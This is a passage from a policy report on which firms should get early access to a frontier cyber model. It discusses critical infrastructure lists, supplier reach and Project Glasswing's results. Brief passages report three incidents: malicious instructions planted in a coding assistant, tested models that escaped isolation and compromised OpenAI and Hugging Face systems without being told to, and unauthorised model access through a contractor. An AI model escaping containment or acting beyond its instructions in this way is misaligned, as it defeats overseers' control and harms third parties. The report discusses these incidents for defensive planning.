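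Almost any business fits somewhere on that list. The food sector includes businesses that serve food, such as sandwich shops, and the commercial facilities sector includes shops and hotels. The government facilities sector has nearly 900,000 buildings and other structures. Adding a size threshold doesn't help much. In 2024 CISA proposed a rule on reporting cyber incidents that would exempt many smaller companies, but it still expected the rule to cover about 316,000 organisations. By comparison, OpenAI's preview in June had about 20 places, and Annex A had a little over 100 entries.

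An issue brief from Auburn University (2025) argues that the United States has broadened the term "critical infrastructure" for thirty years, until it no longer helps anyone set priorities. That criticism is fair when the term is applied to early access, but the sectors were meant to organise voluntary cooperation. This is mostly the exchange of warnings and advice, and a warning loses little when another thousand firms receive it. Early access becomes riskier with each recipient, so it needs a much narrower test.

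### Narrower lists

The first American attempt at a narrower list went badly. The Department of Homeland Security's database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, after the department asked the states for nominations. The entries included petting zoos and water parks as well as nuclear power plants and dams. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York entered subway stations individually.

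In 2007 Congress required a classified list of assets whose loss would be catastrophic for the nation or a region. The Department of Homeland Security set thresholds for deaths, economic loss, length of evacuation and effects on national security. By May 2021 the list was down to 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top tier, but CISA and others told congressional auditors it was of little use. Some states had stopped nominating assets, and several said they lacked the expertise to work out what would happen if a complex system failed, which can make even a short list poor.

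Later lists are more useful for selecting partners because they name organisations or concentrate on cyberattacks. Section 9 of Executive Order 13636, which President Obama signed in 2013, told the Secretary of Homeland Security to identify infrastructure where a cyber incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects. In 2024 President Biden's National Security Memorandum 22 extended the idea to "systemically important entities". CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* explains that the test is whether disruption could cause nationally significant harm that cascades from one system to others. Early access is supposed to address hacking by rival states, and CISA's director at the time, Jen Easterly, told reporters that the threat had shifted from terrorism towards this kind of hacking, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Critical infrastructure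 blueprint gets long-awaited update* (2024).

Australia and the European Union have built comparable lists by statute.

| List | Who decides | Test | Number listed | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Section 9 list (2013) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A cyber incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects | Not public | Order apparently never revoked; the 2024 list builds on it |
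| US systemically important entities (2024) | CISA, with the agencies for each sector | Disruption could cause nationally significant, cascading harm | Not public | Memorandum under review since March 2025 |
| Australian systems of national significance | Minister for Home Affairs | The asset is already critical and has national significance, judged partly by what depends on it | More than 160 by 2023 | In force |
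| EU critical entities | Each member state | The entity provides an essential service, and an incident would disrupt it significantly | Varies by country | In force; states had until July 2026 to identify them |

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act lets the government require the operator of a declared system to carry out vulnerability assessments. None of the other lists links a firm's status so directly to the work early access is meant for. The EU's directive on critical entities has governments consider how many people use a service, the provider's market share and whether customers have an alternative. Governments choosing partners for early access could also consider alternatives, because a port whose ships could use three neighbouring ports has a weaker claim than the only port on an island.

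The Section 9 order barred the Secretary from listing commercial information technology products or consumer technology services, so a government that gave early access only to listed companies would leave out the makers of much of the software that infrastructure operators run. One merit of the order's procedure was that it required the Secretary to tell owners in confidence that they were listed and let them ask for reconsideration. No one has described a comparable process for firms left off Annex A.

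The list of systemically important entities would be the natural starting point in the United States, but it may not be well maintained. The law firm Wiley's *New White House Policy Previews Increased Cybersecurity Oversight and Regulation* noted in 2024 that the government would not publish the list. President Trump ordered a review of the memorandum behind the list in March 2025, with recommendations due that September, but early in 2026 the Congressional Research Service could not establish whether anyone had delivered them. CISA has also lost many of the people who would maintain the list. According to House testimony in the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Data Centers, Telecommunications Networks, and Space-Based Systems* (2026), CISA put its own vacancy rate in key areas at 40 percent.

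CISA may not have much say in choosing partners either. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported in November that CISA was missing from the new White House group meant to work with infrastructure operators on AI security. Experts told Geller that the group could stumble without it. If the officials who help choose partners don't consult CISA, they may rebuild its list from memory or rely on the developers' customer lists.

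### Sector, asset or function

"Operates critical infrastructure" could mean that a firm belongs to one of the 16 designated sectors, that it runs a particular asset whose loss would seriously harm the country, or that it performs a function the country can't do without. These definitions can produce quite different lists of firms.

Soon after its founding in 2018, CISA identified 55 "national critical functions", grouped under the headings connect, distribute, manage and supply. They include generating electricity, supplying water and conducting elections. CISA's definition closely follows the statute's, but it covers activities rather than property. The aim in protecting a function is to keep the electricity on when a substation fails, perhaps by building a second one so that neither is critical, rather than to find the most important substation and put a fence around it.

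In a hypothetical region with plenty of spare generating capacity, one power company owns a very large plant and another owns a small station that can start without outside power. The region would need the small station to restart its grid after a blackout. Ranking assets by function rather than size may well put the small station first.

How critical a facility is can depend on circumstances. In January 2019, a fire broke out at a small, rural gas pumping station in Michigan on the coldest day of the year. The governor asked residents to turn down their heating to keep the whole gas system from collapsing, and carmakers temporarily stopped production. On a mild day, the same fire might have been a local problem. The station's sector and size would have given little warning of this risk. An analyst would have had a better chance of spotting it by asking how homes would get gas in extreme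 cold and what else could supply it.

Function is therefore the best of the three meanings for choosing partners, but the hardest to apply. Thousands of companies perform a function such as "generate electricity", so the selector still has to ask which companies' failure would interrupt it and how quickly others could take over. The test for systemically important entities uses roughly these criteria and produces a list of firms, so it seems a better basis for selection than sector membership or an inventory of assets. The list would need updating, though, and someone would have to check that the firms on it can use a model.

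### Why operators might come first

The argument for giving operators early access ahead of other firms can be set out like this:

1. When an attacker disrupts a vital service, the attack falls on its operator.
2. Operators know their own systems better than anyone else does.
3. Early access lets operators fix those systems before attackers have a comparable model.
4. So operators should come first.

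In the campaign known as Volt Typhoon, Chinese state hackers broke into American transport networks, energy grids and water utilities and then waited. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies describes this as preparation for disrupting those services in a future crisis. But the organisation that suffers an attack is not always the one whose software let the attacker in. In CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former CISA official points out that one flaw in a cloud service or an industrial software platform can harm hospitals, pipelines, water utilities and banks at the same time.

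Operators of critical infrastructure know how their equipment fits together. A water company knows which controller opens which valve, which alarms its staff ignore and which machines its staff avoid restarting. A model can't learn this from source code, and it matters for safety as well as for finding flaws, since an input that only crashes a controller on a test bench could stop a pump supplying a city. But operators often know little about the inside of the controller, because another company designed it and sold it to them as a sealed product.

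That gap is the main problem with the third premise. Salt Typhoon, a separate Chinese campaign, got into at least nine American telecommunications and internet companies, including AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, through flaws in Cisco routers. With a frontier model beforehand, one of those carriers could have probed its routers from the outside and might have found a flaw, but it couldn't have rewritten Cisco's software. It would have had to report the flaw, wait for Cisco to write a patch and then install it across its network.

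In the head-start condition *d* + *R* < *H* (search plus remediation must take less time than the head start), *R* has two main parts when the operator didn't write the software: the time *S* that the supplier takes to confirm the flaw and write a fix, and the time *I* that passes before the operator installs it. The condition becomes

*d* + *S* + *I* < *H*.

Giving the operator a model shortens *d*. It may also shorten *I* a little, because the operator can prepare for the patch, but it barely changes *S*. For example, suppose a power station has a head start of 90 days (these numbers are invented too). Its engineers find a flaw in a turbine controller on day 10, and the supplier delivers a patch on day 40. The station can only install the patch with the turbine stopped, and the next planned stop is on day 150. Even though the engineers have done everything right, the turbine is exposed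 for two months, from the end of the head start on day 90 until the stop.

Operators could instead disconnect the controller from outside networks, switch off the vulnerable feature, block the kind of message that triggers the flaw or replace the device. If disconnecting it takes five days, the turbine is out of remote attackers' reach by day 15, well within the head start. *Trump admin moves to block risky foreign technology from US power grid* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that an August 2026 executive order on risky foreign technology could require electricity grid operators to take similar steps, isolating or replacing equipment already in use.

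These measures cost money and have side effects. A utility that cuts off remote access has to send engineers to each site for work they used to do remotely, and replacing equipment across a network can take longer than waiting for the patch. But the measures do mean that the third premise still partly holds. Early access lets operators fix the software they write themselves, correct their own settings and user accounts, and shield equipment they can't repair. A large bank that writes much of its own payment software can do all of this. A utility that buys everything ready-made can do only some of it, and the many small hospitals, banks and utilities without security staff may not be able to do even that much.

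The argument therefore supports repairing vital operators' systems first, but giving an operator the model only if it can change or shield what it tests. For the turbine controller, it would be better for the supplier to run the model on the source code and for the power station to provide its configuration and a spare unit for testing. The power station would still have to wait for the supplier, but the supplier could start looking for flaws on the first day, and the engineers could tell it which ones would matter most in a working plant.

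### A cloud provider, a code foundation and a defence contractor

Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, are hard to classify because their data centres and services fall partly in the information technology sector and partly in communications. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies wants Congress to make CISA explain where they belong. The classification hardly matters for selection, because a large provider qualifies on any of the three meanings. In October 2025, a configuration error in one Amazon Web Services region disrupted many companies, including AT&T, Delta Air Lines, Venmo, Zoom and several banks.

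The argument for admitting operators also applies especially well to cloud providers. They write much of the software they run and can install a fix across their data centres without waiting for customers to schedule it. Giving them access would not protect everything, since customers remain responsible for the programs they run on rented machines. Even so, if a government admitted only one kind of operator, cloud providers would be a sensible choice.

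An open-source foundation supports software that anyone may use and modify. The Apache Software Foundation, for example, hosts Log4j, a small event-recording program that other developers had built into an enormous number of products. When a serious flaw in Log4j became public in December 2021, companies around the world spent weeks finding out where they were using the program. The foundation could be placed in the information technology sector, which includes software developers, but it runs no power station, hospital or payment system, so it does not operate critical infrastructure in any ordinary sense.

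A strict rule that partners must operate critical infrastructure would exclude the people best placed to repair Log4j. A definition of "operate" broad enough to include them would also include almost every software maker. It is better to let the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, fail this criterion and qualify for a separate reason, which is that so many others depend on its code.

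Defence contractors form their own critical infrastructure sector, with more than 100,000 companies. The law counts harm to security as well as to the economy and health, so a contractor can be critical even if the public never uses anything it makes. But its most serious loss may be the theft of a design rather than a halt in production. If hackers stop work at a shipyard for a week, a ship is late, but if they steal the design of the ship's sonar, the damage could last for decades. Early access might help with either problem, but most tests for critical infrastructure are about the loss of a service, and only the work stoppage resembles that.

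The function test separates contractors fairly well. A contractor that runs the ground station for a military satellite performs a service that the armed forces need today, while one designing an aircraft for the 2040s does not, although it has secrets to guard. Governments also have a practical reason not to give contractors many of the places, since much of the contractors' most sensitive code is classified and they may not be able to put it into a commercial model at all. The NSA, part of the contractors' main customer, already examines covered models and might be able to test shared weapons systems itself.

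### The proposal to make AI a sector

In August 2026 the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the President designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. Its paper *The Invisible Backbone* defines the sector broadly to include AI models and their weights (the learned numbers that make a model work), data centres built for AI, specialised chips and the factories that make them, and the services that deliver models to customers. CISA would lead the government's work with the sector.

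The proposal uses a four-part test that CISA drew up for new sectors. The candidate must be a coherent group of assets or systems with common functions, and its disruption must be debilitating. Existing arrangements must be failing to manage the risk, and the sector must stand to benefit from the coordination that designation brings. The argument for AI is that banks, energy companies, federal agencies and the armed forces increasingly rely on models from a few developers, so one compromised model could cause failures in many places at once.

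Some of the proposal's evidence for creating a new sector is weaker than it looks. In a 2024 survey, 64 percent of federal employees said they used AI at least several times a week. This shows that AI is popular, but the test is what happens when the service stops, and an official who drafts letters with a chatbot can still write them without it. The proposal also cites Iran's attack on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. Such data centres already belong to existing sectors, so the attack is a reason to protect them better, but not clearly a reason to create a new sector.

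In July 2025, an attacker slipped malicious instructions into Amazon's coding assistant, which had 964,000 installations. Only a syntax error kept the instructions from running. Developers had given the assistant access to the environments where they write other programs. If many such tools share a model, a fault in that model could spread in much the same way, and the affected companies might have no quick replacement.

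Former officials question making AI a critical infrastructure sector more than they question AI's importance. Matt Hayden, who worked on infrastructure risk as an assistant secretary of homeland security, expects the government to cover frontier models eventually, but thinks it could do so through the information technology or communications sector. He also expects a bureaucratic turf war over who would lead, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. Space systems are a precedent. CISA acknowledged in 2021 that they should become a sector, and advocates were still asking Congress for it in 2026. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk centre, says the existing 16 sectors work very unevenly, so one more might not achieve much.

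A quicker route has existed since July 2026, when CISA set up ANCHOR-CI, a system of councils in which companies advise the government on protecting infrastructure. Hayden says it lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. OpenAI or Anthropic could join the information technology sector that way without a presidential directive, and the government could see whether the arrangement works before creating a new sector. Trying this first seems more sensible, although it lets one official decide who counts as critical.

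Designation brings federal help, often free of charge, such as incident response, security software and threat intelligence. It would not in itself bring early access. But if a government selected partners by sector, the new designation would make chip designers, chip factories and data-centre companies eligible as well as the developers. Selecting from the other 16 sectors has the same problem.

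Designating AI developers as critical infrastructure could matter only for access to rivals' models, since a developer doesn't need early access to its own. Such access could improve security. For example, a new Anthropic model might find a flaw in OpenAI's servers before attackers use it to steal OpenAI's most capable model, a theft that may end every defender's head start. But OpenAI would also get an early look at a competitor's product. The government could avoid this by having its own testers, or an independent security firm, run Anthropic's model against OpenAI's systems and report only the flaws to OpenAI, which could then fix them without using the model.

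## How much of a sector's shared technology a firm controls

Operators of critical infrastructure mostly run technology made by other firms, and operators across a whole sector use the same products. A firm that controls one of these products can fix a flaw in it for all its customers, including those that will never have access to a frontier model.

### The stack in a hospital

When a hospital doctor prescribes an intravenous antibiotic, the order depends on at least seven layers, and the hospital usually wrote none of them.

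| Layer | What it does for the prescription | Who writes a fix | Who installs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | A pump delivers the drug at the set rate | The device maker | The hospital or the maker's technicians, often one device at a time |
| Clinical applications | The health record stores the order and checks for allergies | A vendor such as Epic or Oracle Health | The vendor if it hosts the system, otherwise the hospital |
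| Messaging | Interface software passes the order to the pharmacy | The interface vendor | Usually the hospital |
| Identity | A directory checks the doctor's password and permissions | Often Microsoft | The hospital, or Microsoft for the cloud version |
| Operating systems and security software | They run and guard the computers | Microsoft and security firms such as CrowdStrike | The hospital for most system patches; security firms can often install their own |
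| Networks and hosting | They carry and store the data | Equipment makers and cloud providers | The hospital for its own routers, the cloud provider for its data centres |
| Open-source components | They encrypt and process data inside the other layers | Volunteers, foundations or small companies | Each vendor rebuilds its product, then the customer updates |

Almost every hospital needs all seven layers, but hospitals buy different products, so most suppliers control only a share of a layer. How a repair gets installed also matters (see the last column of the table). A cloud provider can install its own repair overnight, while a pump maker may have to wait for thousands of hospitals to locate their pumps.

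### One partner, 800 hospitals

Suppose one vendor supplies the health record system at 800 of a country's 2,000 hospitals. If the vendor gets early access, its engineers can search the system's source code for flaws, write fixes and send them to all 800. A single hospital with the same access could at best report a flaw and shield its own copy.

The figure of 800 hospitals is an upper limit, because the fix protects only those that install it before attackers have a comparable model. If 75% of them do, it protects 600. A rival with only 650 customers would protect more hospitals if it hosted the software itself and could update everyone at once.

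Going through the vendor also lowers the risk of a leak. Suppose each partner has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking the model during the head start, independently of the others, which is the total risk if the vendor is the only partner. If all 800 hospitals had the model instead, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or about 55 percent.

After the fix, an attacker can still get into those hospitals' systems through a router or a pump. A government that wants to protect hospitals therefore needs partners in several layers of the technology stack.

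### What counts as control

Control here means the power to change technology that other organisations run. Market share, often used as a proxy for control, can overstate or understate it. A reseller may handle a third of a sector's software sales without being able to change the software. The Linux kernel runs most of the world's servers, but its share of revenue is close to zero because it is free.

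Operators depend on a product if its loss would hurt them, even if nobody controls it any longer. For example, a hospital may still use a scanner whose maker went bankrupt ten years ago. The scanner needs protection, but no supplier is left to receive the model, so the hospital will have to isolate the scanner or replace it.

A firm's size is also a poor guide to how much shared technology it controls. A supermarket chain with 300,000 employees may control only its own software, while Log4j, a logging library used across many industries, had a handful of volunteer maintainers when its flaw became public in 2021.

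### Measures a selector could use

The easiest measure is the number of operators that depend on a product. The count should include operators that use the product as a component of something else, such as a hospital whose pumps contain a particular encryption library. Some suppliers publish a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components and lets a selector trace these indirect dependencies. American regulators have required one for new connected medical devices since 2023.

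A selector should then weigh what the product does. Software that plans canteen menus at all 2,000 hospitals matters less than software that sets drug doses at 200.

The time an operator needs to switch suppliers matters mainly relative to the length of the head start. If replacing a health record system takes two years and the head start lasts 90 days, customers can't switch away from a flawed product in time, whereas they could replace a video-calling program within a week.

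These measures describe how much damage a flaw could do. To judge whether early access would help, a selector also needs to know whether the firm can write a fix and get it installed. The selector can ask whether the firm holds the source code, has the legal right to change it, and can install an update without waiting for the customer. The most useful question is probably what share of customers had installed the fix 30 days after the firm's last serious flaw. Many suppliers already collect that figure, and it gives a rough value for *q*.

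### How the EU and the UK designate suppliers

Financial regulators in Europe already use several of these measures. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and crypto companies. Any outside firm selling them computing, software, data analysis or network services counts as a technology provider, but only "critical" providers come under EU-level oversight, as RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains.

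Each financial firm keeps a register of its technology contracts, noting which ones support critical or important functions. The EU's three financial supervisors, for banking, insurance and securities, collected these registers and used them to assess the suppliers. Under Article 31 of the act, they consider how many financial firms a supplier serves, how large those firms are and how important they are to the financial system, how far they rely on the supplier for critical functions, and how hard the supplier would be to replace. The supervisors then notified the candidates, which could reply with a reasoned statement, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025).

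The European Supervisory Authorities published their list of critical ICT providers on 18 November 2025 (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*). The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the list has 19 companies. They include the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Google Cloud, IBM, the London Stock Exchange Group, Microsoft, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*.

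Under a 2023 British law, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if a failure of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury has to consider how heavily essential activities rely on those services, and how many and what kinds of firms use them. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025. A year later, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and a parliamentary committee was pressing it to start.

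Both tests assess what would happen if a supplier failed, which financial supervisors need to know, but not whether the supplier can repair anything. Microsoft writes the software that banks run, but Tata Consultancy Services often maintains systems that belong to its customers or to other vendors, so it might need their permission to change the code. The registers also miss open-source projects, because they record contracts and a bank has no contract with the volunteers who wrote a free library inside its payment system. A government could use such a list to find candidates quickly, but it would have to check separately whether they have the power to make repairs, and look elsewhere for open-source projects.

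### What the CrowdStrike outage showed about reach

CrowdStrike, an American security company, isn't on the EU's list, although in one morning in July 2024 it crashed more computers than most of the listed firms could. Its Falcon software runs in the core of the operating system to detect attacks, so if Falcon crashes, the computer does too. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, the company sent out a small configuration file to help Falcon recognise a new attack technique. The file required 21 inputs, but the installed software supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing input, Windows crashed.

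CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, which was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Many crashed again at every restart before they could download the correction, so staff had to delete the file by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. Parametrix, which analyses risk for insurers, put the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft at $5.4 billion. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals whose networks they could examine.

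CrowdStrike could have used the same channel to send a repair to the same machines in 78 minutes. Few suppliers could do that, because with most products customers have to install updates themselves. CrowdStrike's Falcon software took configuration files automatically, even at companies that had chosen to delay new versions of the program.

CrowdStrike's speed would make it a valuable partner, but that speed also spread its mistake. Partners with early access will write many fixes in a hurry, so some will be faulty. A selector should prefer suppliers that send each update to a small share of machines first, watch for problems, and can reverse it. CrowdStrike began staging its configuration updates this way after the outage. Staging may take a day or two of the head start, but that is much better than an outage at a third of the hospitals.

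### Project Glasswing's choice of partners

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, is the best-documented attempt to choose partners because other organisations use their technology. Eleven organisations joined at the start: the software and cloud companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects; and one bank, JPMorganChase. All but the bank make or maintain technology that others use. Anthropic also gave the model, Mythos Preview, to more than 40 other organisations that "build or maintain critical software infrastructure" (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). It promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

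The company explained its choice in a progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). It argued that when the partners fix flaws in their own code, they reduce the risk for the many organisations that rely on it. The same reasoning applies to the example of the 800 hospitals.

On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more partners from over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added organisations in power, water, health care, communications and hardware because the first group included few from those industries, and that many of the new partners were vendors or nonprofits whose code others depend on. The new partners reportedly included NATO, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). All had to meet security requirements before they got the model.

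Anthropic gave as a reason its estimate that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. No American water utility serves nearly that many, so a threshold of this size favours suppliers and the largest operators. Anthropic didn't explain how it made the estimate, which measures how far harm could spread rather than how widely a partner could distribute a repair.

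After the June export controls interrupted the programme, Anthropic began to reach defenders through other companies' products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security tools that run the model in the background and give the user only a result, such as a suggested patch, so the user can't ask the model to write an attack. A supplier can therefore pass on much of the benefit of early access to its customers without giving them access to the model. This makes the supplier's reach more valuable and adds less leak risk than giving every customer an account.

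On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a broader programme with three levels of access, and existing members moved to the level called Specialized Access. Two days later it started a separate programme for the equipment that runs power grids, water systems and transport. *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that this programme works through 11 companies, including Accenture, Deloitte, Dragos and Rockwell Automation. These firms all reach many operators, but Rockwell can rewrite the software in the industrial controllers it makes, while Deloitte can only advise utilities about them.

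### Flaws found and flaws fixed

After a month, most of Glasswing's first partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, and together they had found more than ten thousand. Anthropic did not say how many they had fixed in total. But it did report that a Palo Alto Networks release had more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Microsoft expected its patch releases to keep growing. In August, however, ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) reported that Microsoft was struggling to fix flaws fast enough, and that dozens of its engineers and managers had met in mid-May to discuss Glasswing.

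Much more is public about Anthropic's own search of open-source software, in which its models scan widely used projects and it reports the flaws to the maintainers, the people who look after the code. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these counts:

| Stage, at 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
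| Reported to maintainers of 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

(Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers, without the outside review.)

So maintainers had patched about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them. In May the share was 14 percent, or 75 of 530, though that count covered only serious flaws. In June the security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Anthropic said in its defence that the industry normally gives software makers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and that many reports were still new.

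The most detailed outside count, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), is harsher. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the firm, which sells vulnerability data, found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. He compared that with the 37,966 candidates and called it "a staggering failure". The comparison is unfair, since maintainers can't repair flaws that nobody has reported to them. The ledger may also lag behind the dashboard's figure of 629, because Anthropic keeps most details of a finding hidden until its disclosure period ends. Garrity's comparison over time is harder to rebut. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added 4,613 entries to the ledger, but the number marked as fixed rose by only 15. Entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670, and Garrity suspects that other people had found and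 fixed many of those flaws while the reports were pending.

Garrity also counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited only two of them. Defenders may have fixed the flaws before attackers could exploit them, or most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers.

Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". But these figures are a poor test of how Glasswing chose its partners. They cover code maintained by volunteers and small teams, while the partners were mostly companies repairing their own products, and those companies have published much less. One comparison in the May report suggests that owning the code helps. In three weeks, business customers using an older public model had patched over 2,100 flaws, and Anthropic attributed their speed largely to their fixing their own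 code. Those flaws may have been less serious, though, and a fix to a company's private software protects only that company.

### Open-source maintainers

More operators depend on some open-source projects than on almost any company. One such project is wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

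Maintainers can write and publish such a fix but can't install it. Every manufacturer that uses the library has to rebuild its product with the new version, and then every customer has to update. So in the head-start condition *d* + *S* + *I* < *H*, the supplier's time *S* includes the time taken by the maintainer and by each vendor between the maintainer and the operator. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer has released a fix, but Anthropic warns that the fix may not be widely installed.

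Maintainers are also short of time. In the spring, they took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. By October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of its more than 29,000 candidate flaws, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). It responded with a free service that sends findings to projects without waiting for human review.

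The maintainers then have to review the reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, received 45 from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. According to Anthropic's dashboard, 94 percent of the findings that the outside firms checked were real flaws, but that figure includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainer may never fix. Both results can be right, but curl's is more useful to a project deciding whether it can cope with the reports.

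The service's entry rules, described in Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, come close to a working version of this criterion. Anthropic says it considers how exposed a project is to remote attack, how many users and other projects depend on it, how critical it is to security and in which sectors. It also wants projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. That rule is sensible for a service that produces more reports, but it excludes overloaded projects, which may be the ones attackers would choose.

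For most of these projects, a government would do better to give early access to a foundation or security firm with paid engineers. The engineers could confirm each flaw, then write and test a patch, so the maintainer would only have to review the result. The Linux Foundation was one of Glasswing's first partners, and in August Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers. These credits pay for use of the model, but maintainers are short of people.

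### Does this reward dominant firms?

Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft are on the EU's list and were among Glasswing's first partners. Any test based on reach will keep choosing firms like these, which looks like a prize for having cornered a market. (Early access can also help them win more customers, a problem for the rules on favouritism.)

The usual reply is that the criterion is based on the ability to deliver fixes. A hospital that runs Windows needs Microsoft to repair it, however Microsoft gained its market share. Giving the model to a smaller competitor would not help that hospital unless it switched, which could take years. I see no good alternative to giving the dominant firm access when only that firm can repair the flaws.

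A dominant firm may not fix a flaw even when it can. Microsoft ended free support for most users of Windows 10 in October 2025, when many organisations still ran it. A supplier also has less reason to fix flaws quickly when its customers can't leave. A government can make early access conditional on fixes, including fixes for old versions that infrastructure operators still run, and check how quickly the firm fixed its last serious flaws.

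The reply is also weaker when a government has more than one place to fill. In the invented hospital market, suppose two smaller vendors each supply the health record systems at 600 hospitals. Once the largest vendor is a partner, admitting these two would extend repairs to the other 1,200 hospitals. A ranking by total reach might instead give the next place to a big software company whose products run at the 800 hospitals the largest vendor already serves. Counting only the hospitals and layers that no existing partner can repair would favour the smaller vendors without any special allowance for small firms.

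## Whether a firm can guard the model and act on what it finds

The vendor that supplies health records to 800 hospitals would still be a poor partner if its contractors shared passwords or if it had nobody free to write fixes. Guarding a model and repairing software are separate jobs that different people do in most companies, although both are often called "security capability".

A firm may be able to guard the model but not act on what it finds, or the reverse. A bank might vet every employee and keep its sensitive files on an isolated network, yet rely for its main accounts system on a supplier that takes months to answer a bug report. The bank would keep the model safe but fix very little with it. A young software company might repair a serious flaw within hours while its whole staff, including freelancers, shares one login. An open-source project can also be better at fixing flaws than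 at guarding the model, even if nobody is careless. Its maintainers know the code better than anyone, but the project has no personnel department and may not know its contributors' real names.

### What a partner has to guard

Partners normally use a restricted model over a network, and the developer keeps the weights on its own computers. A partner is therefore unlikely to leak the model itself, but it can leak the credentials for using the model or what the model has found.

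A stolen password is the simplest way for an outsider to get access to the model. The partner can make this harder by giving each user a named account tied to a physical security key, and by closing the account on the day the user changes jobs. Named accounts also let someone reading the logs notice when an engineer who works on payment software suddenly asks for flaws in a water controller, and ask why. But a complete log contains every flaw the model has reported, so the partner has to guard the log as closely as the findings.

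Employees with legitimate access are harder to stop. A partner can restrict each engineer to the products he or she maintains and require a second person's approval before anyone exports a working attack. The findings stay dangerous until customers install the fixes, which may be months after the partner's access to the model ends. A government should ask where the partner will keep the findings until then and who can read them.

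The model itself can also break into systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy blueprint from October 2026, describes internal tests in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Some partners also get models with reduced safeguards, and most hospitals and utilities would probably contain them no better than OpenAI did. A partner needs a test network with no route to its live systems, and somebody who watches the model's work and can stop it.

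### Access through a contractor

In April 2026, a handful of people in a private online chat gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that they managed this partly because one of them worked for a third-party contractor. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that they used that member's credentials and kept using the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Bloomberg relied on a person familiar with the matter, who supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and that nothing indicated the activity had gone beyond that vendor.

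The contractor was working for the developer, so the case is weak evidence about how well trusted partners guard their access. It does show that a restricted list gives little protection when a supplier's employee has valid credentials. Bloomberg's story appeared two weeks after the announcement, which is a long time for an outsider to have access to a model like this one.

A selector should ask each candidate which outside firms' staff could reach the model, and hold those firms to the same rules. A large bank or telephone company that has outsourced much of its computing could have to list dozens of firms. It might do better to keep contractors out of the project, even if that slows the repairs.

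### What security certificates cover

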